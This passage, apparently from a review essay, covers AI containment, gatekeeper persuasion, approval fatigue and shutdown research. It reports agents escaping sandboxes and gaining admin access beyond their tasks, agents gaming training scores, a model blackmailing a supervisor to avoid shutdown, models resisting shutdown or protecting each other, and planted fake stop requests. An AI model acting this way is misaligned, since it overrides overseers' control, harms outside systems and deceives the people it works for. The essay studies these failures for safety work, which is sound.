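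If containment has the wide meaning he gives it in his book, the claim is close to a truism. A similar definition on P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* page even includes "preserving the ability to steer" a technology. In the narrower technical sense, the claim needs an argument, which might go like this:

1. Developers cannot yet confirm that a very capable system has the aims they intended.
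2. A safeguard that works only when the system has the right aims gives no protection when its aims are wrong.
3. So developers need some limits that hold whatever the system's aims are.
4. They need these limits before they train and test the system, because that is when they know least about it.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Moon and Varshney cite research in which hidden bad behaviour survived standard safety training, and other research in which a model's written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met could give him a reassuring explanation of how to guarantee a superintelligent system's safety. Satya Nadella, his chief executive at Microsoft, has gone further, calling for advanced models to be treated as compromised from the start, according to GadgetBond's *Satya Nadella says AI models need built-in safeguards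 from the start* (2026).

The best support for the fourth premise comes from OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face. It describes how weak boundaries during training had taught models bad habits. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original and copied it. The training process automatically scored this as a success, so the model became more likely to do similar things. In another task, an agent could not set the time on a social media post as instructed, so it explored its environment until it found a way to get administrator access and change the time directly.

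OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that did most of the damage. That model had also been in training while agents had their first message board and unauthorised internet access. In the July tests, it found a new way to set up a board. A leaky sandbox is therefore worse during training than around a finished model, because training can reward behaviour that exploits the leak. Poor containment seems to have made alignment harder, at least in this case.

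The second premise is true but can mislead, because alignment involves more than making requests of a finished system. Training changes the model's weights and therefore what it tends to do. Developers have a great deal of control over training, even when they do not fully understand the result. Requests can also work rather well.

### Fewer attempts, or less damage from each attempt

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its assigned task while working on ExploitGym, the same set of cybersecurity problems. It then ran the model with the control software of one of its public products and that product's instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate with the lighter, generic instructions used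 for research models. The claim that production settings make such attacks more than 100 times rarer comes from this result.

The finding is encouraging but less precise than it sounds. OpenAI changed the instructions and the control software together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. It attributes the software to ChatGPT in one passage of its report and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI writes that the rate "can drop" by this much, which suggests that the rate may fall less in other conditions. The result also comes from a single evaluation, which OpenAI designed after it knew what had gone wrong. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, and that simple measures cut this by up to 96 percent.

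Even if attacks become a hundred times rarer, a company that runs many tasks can still face some. Suppose one task in 1,000 leads to an attack on an outside system, and better instructions reduce this to one in 100,000. A company that ran a million such tasks could expect ten attacks instead of 1,000. If agents can share what they find, as OpenAI's did, one successful break-in may help many other agents.

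Anthropic divides the risk from its own agents in a way that makes the roles of alignment and containment clearer. Part of the risk is the likelihood of a failure, and the rest is how much damage a failure could do. In simplified form:

expected harm = (probability of a failure) × (damage if it happens)

Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the probability of a failure, but the potential damage has grown because agents are more capable and companies give them more access. A year before it wrote this, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026, such access was routine. If the probability of a failure falls by a factor of 100 while the possible damage grows by the same factor, the expected harm does not change. Containment limits the possible damage even if the developer has misjudged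 how likely a failure is.

In a LessWrong post on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this focus on damage overlooks the important failure, which was one of alignment. In his view, a model fails as soon as it tries to hack something it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack primarily as a security issue, but later came to see that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it.

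This is a good way to judge a model, because a developer who counts only successful escapes will learn little about what the model would do with a better opportunity. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore a reason to keep studying failed attempts, but it does not show that developers can leave the boundary until later. The successful attempts harmed the companies whose systems the agents broke into, and a working boundary would have protected those companies from a badly aligned model.

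### Whether containment only buys time

Another objection is that containment works for now but cannot last. Neither Vernor Vinge nor Babcock and colleagues regarded it as a long-term solution. The reasoning is that every complicated barrier has undiscovered flaws, more capable systems find them faster, and companies keep adding openings to make their agents more useful. Schneier on Security quotes the view that an ordinary virtual machine already has "too much attack surface" for a capable agent.

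How long a box lasts depends on whether its defences improve faster than the system inside. Suppose there is a probability *h* each month that the system gets out. If *h* stays the same, the chance that the box holds for *t* months is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. The table below starts with an invented monthly risk of 2 percent and compares three ways it might develop:

| Monthly risk of escape | Holds for 1 year | Holds for 3 years | Holds for 5 years |
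|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 78% | 65% | 63% |
| Stays at 2 percent | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| Doubles every year | 78% | 18% | under 0.1% |

All three boxes look equally good after a year, so a good first year is weak evidence that containment will last unless people also know whether the risk is rising or falling.

The evidence on whether containment can hold against a more capable system is mixed. In July, OpenAI's agents needed only about a day to get past the company's repairs. OpenAI has since put separate network controls at two levels around high-risk work, and it is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research environments. Defenders, unlike attackers, can also choose what to connect. A developer willing to give up some usefulness can remove a complicated service, so the risk does not have to rise as fast as the model's abilities. It is unclear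 whether companies under commercial pressure will give up that usefulness.

Even if containment only buys time, that time may be very useful. Developers could use it to study the system, find out why it misbehaves and train a better one. The time would be much less useful if they treated a year without incidents as proof of safety and spent it making the system more capable.

### Agents that influence each other

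In September 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reviewed these arguments and raised a problem that stronger isolation of each agent would not solve. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green starts from the message board through which OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents changed one another's behaviour.

Green thinks the same thing could happen among agents that the public uses. Personal assistants are already connected through the email, shared documents and chat messages they read and write. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. An AI version would need a message that takes control of an agent and an agent that passes the message on, and Green argues that both now exist. He also reports that OpenAI's alignment group has shown models spreading self-copying instructions of this kind, although nobody had yet seen this outside an experiment.

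In this scenario, each sandbox could work as its owner intended. The message arrives and leaves by email, which the assistant needs to do its job. The owner could cut off the assistant's email, but that would mostly defeat its purpose. The owner could also have another system inspect every message, but it would miss some. A better aligned assistant would recognise the instructions as an attack and ignore them. Alignment is hard to replace here because the harm travels through a connection that has to stay open.

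Suleyman argues that a superintelligent system needs alignment as well as containment. In his 2025 essay he wrote that people will have to contain and align a self-improving system constantly, "in perpetuity". He told Bloomberg that both were "necessary prerequisites" for releasing a superintelligent system, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. In an interview with Axios, reported in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should have* (2026), he made alignment a condition for building such a system at all: "if we can't align it we should not build it."

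That last rule is difficult to apply on its own. Developers can learn something from smaller models, but they cannot be sure how well their methods work on a more capable system until they train and test one. If they follow the rule honestly, they will sometimes have to build a system, find that they cannot align it and abandon it. Until they abandon it, they would have a capable and badly aligned system on their computers, with only containment to protect everyone else from it.

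## The people who deal with a contained system: persuasion and approval fatigue

A contained system can escape by getting someone to open its barriers, so the gatekeeper, the person who decides what the system may receive, send or do, is part of the containment. Writers on advanced AI have mostly worried about a very clever system persuading its gatekeeper. Today's coding agents present a more mundane problem, because their gatekeepers get so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

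### Systems that only answer questions

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control one, including restricting it to plain text and resetting it after each question so that it cannot build up knowledge of the people questioning it. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

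The danger is that people act on the answers. An oracle that would gain from being free might feign benevolence, offer bribes or make threats. It might also give answers that look harmless but change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove an oracle's motive to seek release through its answers. In their worst case, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would get it released, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. If the operators switched the oracle off every time before reading its answer, it would lose that motive, but it would also have no reason to answer well.

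Their solution is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

1. The operators ask for a number that somebody can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. After the oracle answers, a random process that it cannot influence decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of this is small, perhaps 1 in 100.
3. If the answer is not hidden, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
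4. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is the square of the error. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is hidden, *o* the answer, *m* the average profit to expect if nobody reads the answer, and *v* the variance of that profit. Then

expected reward = −*p* × [*v* + (*o* − *m*)²]

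The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so the answer cannot change *m* or *v*. The oracle therefore does best by answering *m*, its honest estimate. A manipulative answer earns nothing extra, because it can influence people only if they read it, and in that case the reward is already fixed at zero.

The operators read about 99 in 100 answers, and those answers are useful because the oracle has to produce them before it has information about whether anyone will read them.

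### What the counterfactual oracle costs

The oracle's answers predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 without a published prediction, the oracle correctly answers 6, but publishing that answer raises the profit to 7.8.

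An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would predict 10.5, the only prediction that would come true once published (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). It would be perfectly accurate, but only because publishing the prediction had moved the market. For some questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. A health ministry, for example, might ask how many people an epidemic would kill if nobody gave a warning.

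The method also has practical drawbacks. The question must have an exact, measurable result so that the automatic system can score the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The operators also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe a world shaped by the second oracle's answer.

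The design's largest assumption is that reward is the oracle's only aim. A language model trained this way might develop other aims. The design removes one motive for manipulation, but relying on it without other barriers would be risky.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. They warn that combining such answers can be dangerous. Suppose the operators think any 5-bit message is safe but need one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but if both oracles get their rewards only at the end, each could supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, the operators would have to check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before asking the second oracle for its half.

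### Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments

Both designs assume that a clever enough system could talk its way out. Many people doubted this and said they would refuse to let it out. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged such people to a game in which he played the AI and they played the gatekeeper.

The two players talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resist by any means, including ignoring logic or dropping out of character, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or other real-world inducements, and he won only if the gatekeeper knowingly chose to let him out. If the gatekeeper did not, Yudkowsky had to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both sides agreed to publish only the result.

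Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more after people offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. Other people have since tried. Tuxedage reported a win as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but *AI Box Experiment Update #3* records two later losses to opponents who had paid to play. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game from the Gatekeeper's side.

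Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that readers could not say they would have resisted that particular argument. The secrecy is a fair reply to overconfident readers, but it also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have found the fictional AI's case convincing, or thought that a surprising result would draw useful attention to AI risk. *AI-box experiment*, an article on a wiki hostile to Yudkowsky's circle, objects that he won against his own followers and lost to outsiders, and that his official page lists only the two early wins.

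Five games provide very little evidence of how often persuasion works. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal.

It is also hard to say which side the game favoured. The AI player was only human and had only a few hours. But letting out a pretend AI harmed nobody, which was the AI player's biggest advantage. The gatekeeper was also alone and could not walk away, and the AI player decided the result of any test the gatekeeper proposed. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could produce one and declare that it worked.

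In the games, some people who firmly intended to refuse changed their minds after a conversation with another person, so a gatekeeper's confidence is poor evidence of safety. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, argues that past some level of intelligence nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and that at a higher level people should handle even its log files with great care. In their later guidelines, they add that an alarm may have to censor the details of what set it off, since the contained system could have written those details for the staff to read.

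In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that Lemoine came to believe the model was sentient and said so in public. He knew he was testing an AI model, and nobody had given it the goal of persuading him.

### Measured persuasion

Researchers have since run much larger experiments with real models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The conversations moved them an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the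 most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked better, but in the most persuasive set-ups about 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

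An opinion is easier to change than a decision that costs money. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a two-choice quiz while a persuader argued for one of the answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent with a human, though some would have chosen it anyway. Claude's advantage wore off over repeated questions, as people found out that it was unreliable.

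*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a gatekeeper. In the study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, a coding agent setting up a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Across all four scenarios, when the adviser had a hidden goal, people made the choice that served it 65.4 percent of the time.

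Other participants had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. This lowered the figure to 30.4 percent. The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the file scenario this caution was mostly harmless, because users tended to offer the honest agent a few specific files instead of refusing outright.

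However, a warden has to recognise manipulation, and obvious signs of it may be a poor guide. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use manipulative tactics, and another was told only to pursue a hidden goal without deceiving anyone. On public policy, the first used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies and the second in 8.8 percent, but they were about equally persuasive. Both changed more minds than a set of one-sided information cards did, but neither significantly affected how many people donated money. In a financial task, people who had talked to either version were more willing to stake a bonus on their choice.

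### Would a trained gatekeeper do better?

None of these studies tested people whose job was to refuse. Most participants were online volunteers paid a small amount, with no training, no colleagues to consult and little to lose. Moving someone 9 points on a political scale differs greatly from getting an employee to break a security rule, so the effect on a trained gatekeeper could be much smaller.

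There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The experiments lasted minutes, whereas a gatekeeper might work with the same system for months. The system would have to succeed only once. The experiments also used older models than today's. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and that a change in the later stages of training could add more than twice as much. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong link between a model's general ability and its success at persuasion.

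Liu and colleagues saw the effect wear off because quiz takers grew wary of a model that kept giving them wrong answers. This offers limited reassurance about a contained system that gives excellent answers for months. Such a system would earn its gatekeeper's trust, and the gatekeeper would be right to trust it on nearly every question except the most important one.

It seems reasonable, then, to design containment on the assumption that a gatekeeper will sometimes give in. How often is anyone's guess.

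### When the gatekeeper stops reading

Most gatekeepers today are programmers. When Claude Code asked permission for each step, users approved about 93 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic. Within weeks of the product's launch, users began to show approval fatigue, a loss of attention that led Anthropic to add a sandbox.

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so the 93 percent figure does not prove that users are careless. The figure that matters is how many of the harmful requests users refused, which Anthropic does not give. But a high approval rate does explain the fatigue. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who approved everything without reading would be right the other 999 times, and would see no sign of a problem until the dangerous request arrived.

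The sandbox cuts requests by 84 percent, so a user who used to see 100 now sees 16 and can spend about six times as long on each without losing any time. If the 7 requests that users refused are all among those 16, users would approve 56 percent of what is left, and expecting to refuse nearly half of the requests is a good reason to read them. Anthropic has not published the actual rate, and some of the bad requests may be among the 84 that no longer appear, which is acceptable only if the sandbox limits the harm those requests can do.

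Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often. Watching for trouble may well be a better use of their attention than approving each step, but it requires them to notice when the agent has gone off course. Anthropic expects this to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

A request for approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run before users had consented. In the most direct case, a downloaded project could contain settings that ran commands before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder, so even an attentive user could not have refused.

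### Fewer decisions, second opinions and fixed limits

Software can reduce the burden by approving the safer requests, as Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code does. The software does not get tired, but it catches only roughly 83 percent of the cases in which the agent oversteps its task.

Another safeguard is to require a second person's approval, as Guillotine does with its administrators. If each of two people has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving something, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both do so is 1 percent. But their mistakes are not independent when they hear the same argument from the same system. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points come from arguments good enough to convince anybody in the job. Adding the second person then reduces the risk only to about 4.4 percent. The risk may be higher still if both people are tired and each assumes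 that the other has read the request.

A contributor to the forum discussion *AI in a box* suggested choosing gatekeepers with fervent, conflicting beliefs, who would speak to the system only as a group and would all have to agree to release it. An argument that appealed to one person's convictions would then probably put off another. This is sensible for a rare and serious decision, but unworkable for the frequent approvals a coding agent needs.

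Fixed limits, like those of Claude Cowork, avoid approval fatigue by leaving the user nothing to approve. They hold even when someone has tricked the user into starting a harmful task, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials. But they also block legitimate work that nobody anticipated.

The best arrangement probably depends on how bad a mistake would be and how often people need an exception. An agent that fixes accounting software never needs to read the company's cloud passwords, so a fixed limit on access to them wouldn't interfere with its work. Case-by-case checks suit new packages better, because programmers need them often and a colleague can check them. Somebody must still be able to change the fixed limits, and requiring a second person to approve those changes is worth the delay. At least one of the people who decide should have had no conversations with the system,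 and should see the reasons for the change in a colleague's words instead of the system's own.

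## Interrupting a system and switching it off

When a gatekeeper has approved something harmful, people can still limit the damage by stopping the system. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This requires a working switch, operators who notice in time that they should use it, and a system that does not work against them.

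Giving a system an off switch is usually easy. A programmer can end a coding agent's process, a company can cancel the credentials an agent uses to reach its model, and Guillotine's administrators could cut the power. Noticing in time that a system should be stopped is harder, as OpenAI's delayed response in July 2026 showed. It is hardest to establish whether a capable system would interfere with its switch, and researchers have studied this question with mathematics and experiments.

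### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to keep its off switch working. A robot with almost any goal seems to have a reason to disable the switch. As co-author Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In their game, a robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for a human. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It has three options:

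- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average. If the human always allows the action when it would do good and stops the robot when it would do harm, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does best by waiting.

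Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human makes no mistakes, waiting is never the worse choice for the robot, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be either good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot information about what is good for the human. If somebody tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, the press would give no such information. Waiting would then be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

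Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice 30 percent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8, which is still the best option. But if the robot is more confident, and believes the action has a 0.95 probability of being good and 0.05 of being bad, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting for the same human is worth 6.35. The robot then does better by bypassing the switch. It would wait only for a human who was wrong less than about 9.5 percent of the time.

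Sometimes a robot is right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident robot may bypass the human when it should wait. If it believes its action has a 0.95 probability of being good when the true probability is 0.6, it will act at once and lose 2 on average, when it could have gained 1.8 by waiting. A designer could make the robot less confident, but a robot that is too unsure of what people want is not much use. In their simulations, this trade-off became steeper as the robot had more actions to choose from.

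A constant 30 percent error rate is a harsher assumption than the paper's own model, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot aims to serve the human, which is a large part of what alignment is supposed to achieve. Developers cannot directly set a language model's uncertainty to the right level, because its tendencies come from training. The game is therefore more useful for understanding why an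 overconfident system might resist correction than for building one that accepts it.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

A system might also learn to avoid being switched off without reasoning about it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it in to keep it dry. In a simplified version, the robot earns 0.6 for sorting and 1 for carrying, so it should go outside. But the interruptions reduce the average reward for going out to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in.

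Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. It should come to act as if nobody will ever stop it again, however often people have stopped it before.

Orseau and Armstrong achieve this by treating an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. In the warehouse, the operator forces the robot to take the action "stop", which is worth 0, while "carry" keeps its value of 1. The effect then depends on how the robot learns:

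- Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it. Being outside is worth 1, so the robot keeps going out.
- Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if somebody forced it. Being outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot stays in.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires interruptions to fail some of the time at first and become reliable only gradually, because if they always worked from the start, a robot might never try some actions and so never learn their value. Unreliable interruptions may be fine for a warehouse robot, but not for a system that could do serious harm while it is still learning.

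In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treats interrupting a system as one part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building a system that accepts correction. Orseau and Armstrong's method stops one kind of training from teaching an agent to avoid interruptions. It gives no such guarantee for a language model, which is trained on a lot of text about off switches and could work out the disadvantages of one before anyone pressed it.

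### Resisting the switch, or seeking it

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, describes the problem as designing agents that:

1. shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button;
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue their goals competently.

A useless agent could easily meet the first two conditions. The difficulty is to meet all three.

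Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7. Tampering that cut the chance to 10 percent would raise this to 9.4, so the agent would give up as much as 2.4 in value to tamper.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down could remove its reason to resist, but too large a reward gives it a reason to cause the shutdown. If shutting down is worth more to the agent than continuing, it gains by making people more likely to press the switch, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody loses patience. The agent has a reason to interfere unless the two outcomes are worth exactly the same to it, and its estimates of their worth will change as it works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that earlier work on this approach could at best make a robot indifferent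 between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

Thornley proves a general version of this result. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that the proof relies on six assumptions, most of them familiar principles of consistent choice. An agent that satisfies them will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and try to get it pressed if it prefers to shut down. Thornley also proves that more patient agents, which give more weight to outcomes far in the future, will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

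One of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad objects that this overlooks the effect of a request to stop. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, as in the off-switch game, and an agent with some respect for people's wishes would also prefer not to defy them. Thorstad therefore doubts that the theorem shows how hard it would be to stop an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe.

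This objection is reasonable if the agent cares at least somewhat about people. Thorstad thinks an imperfectly aligned agent might still care, much as a disobedient dog does not eat its owner. But operators need the switch most when they have misjudged what the agent cares about, so relying on its concern for people would be risky.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run until the agent shuts down. Such an agent would prefer fixing two bugs in an hour to fixing one bug in an hour, but would have no preference between running for one hour and running for ten. Under some further conditions, the agent plans well for each possible length but ignores how likely each length is.

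For example, suppose a short run is worth 1 and a long run 10, and both are equally likely. Tampering with the switch would reduce the value of either run by 1 and make the long run 90 percent likely. An ordinary agent would tamper, because that raises the average from 5.5 to 8.1. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Tampering would leave it with 0 instead of 1 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

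Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In tests by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, simple agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game longer. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length, while choosing between the lengths more or less at random. If a short game offered 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent would average about 50, whereas one that always chose the long game would get 100. Both would get a perfect score for usefulness, because each game is scored only against the best possible result for its length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

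Whether the loss matters depends on why the run would end. When people have decided to stop an agent, they do not want it to resist so that it can collect the remaining coins. But Thornley's agent would also make no effort to prevent its own computer from crashing, though its owner would probably want it to. Nor does the agent's lack of preference ensure that it will obey, because it might still avoid a shutdown about half the time if it could do so without giving anything up.

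### Do current models stop when people tell them to?

In 2025, Anthropic published its best-known test of how a model responds to a planned shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad also summarises an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but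 only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time when the instruction took priority over everything else.

People disagree about whether this resistance shows a drive to survive. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to shut down. When a team at Google DeepMind made the priority clearer and told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, even when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced. Thorstad adds that carrying on with maths problems harms nobody, that this was one study of one task, and that only Grok 4 remained a serious problem once the instructions were clearer.

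These are good reasons to doubt that the models were trying to survive, but they are less reassuring about the shutdown problem. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no survival instinct either, and it resists being switched off only because it has a job to finish. Clear instructions helped a great deal in an experiment whose researchers knew which conflict to address, but a developer cannot anticipate every conflict an agent will meet.

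Models may also protect each other. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human behaviour from their training data, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. This behaviour could be a problem for companies that use one model to monitor another and report when it should be stopped.

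*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work. The researchers inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of agents doing two sets of software tasks and of coding sessions with real developers. The six kinds of request ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on the other and 1.4 percent in the developer sessions.

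The table covers the command-line tasks, the set with the highest rate. Its last column comes from a separate test without signatures. In that test, the researchers planted fake requests in files and other data that the agents read, so an agent that stopped made a mistake.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
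| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for real requests also tended to stop for fake ones, which would let an attacker halt a company's agents by planting a message in a file. DeepSeek's model did fairly well at both stopping for real requests and ignoring fake ones. Signatures made most of the models much more likely to stop for their operators, so adding signatures seems well worthwhile.

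In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar trade-off in twelve models. To test whether people could stop a model, they told it to wait and give up a higher payoff. To test whether people could exploit it, they told it to act and accept a lower payoff. Seven models mostly obeyed both instructions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 could be stopped without also being exploitable.

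Signatures did not ensure compliance. In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the two sets of software tasks, most of the agents that failed to comply issued their next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

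The failure rates may overstate how often agents resisted shutdown. In about 19 percent of the failures in developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone the shutdown, which may have been a misunderstanding. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether an agent would try to prevent the request from being sent, or how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful aim in training. They also recorded only each agent's response to the request and blocked any commands it issued, so the tests do not show how far an agent would have gone to keep running.

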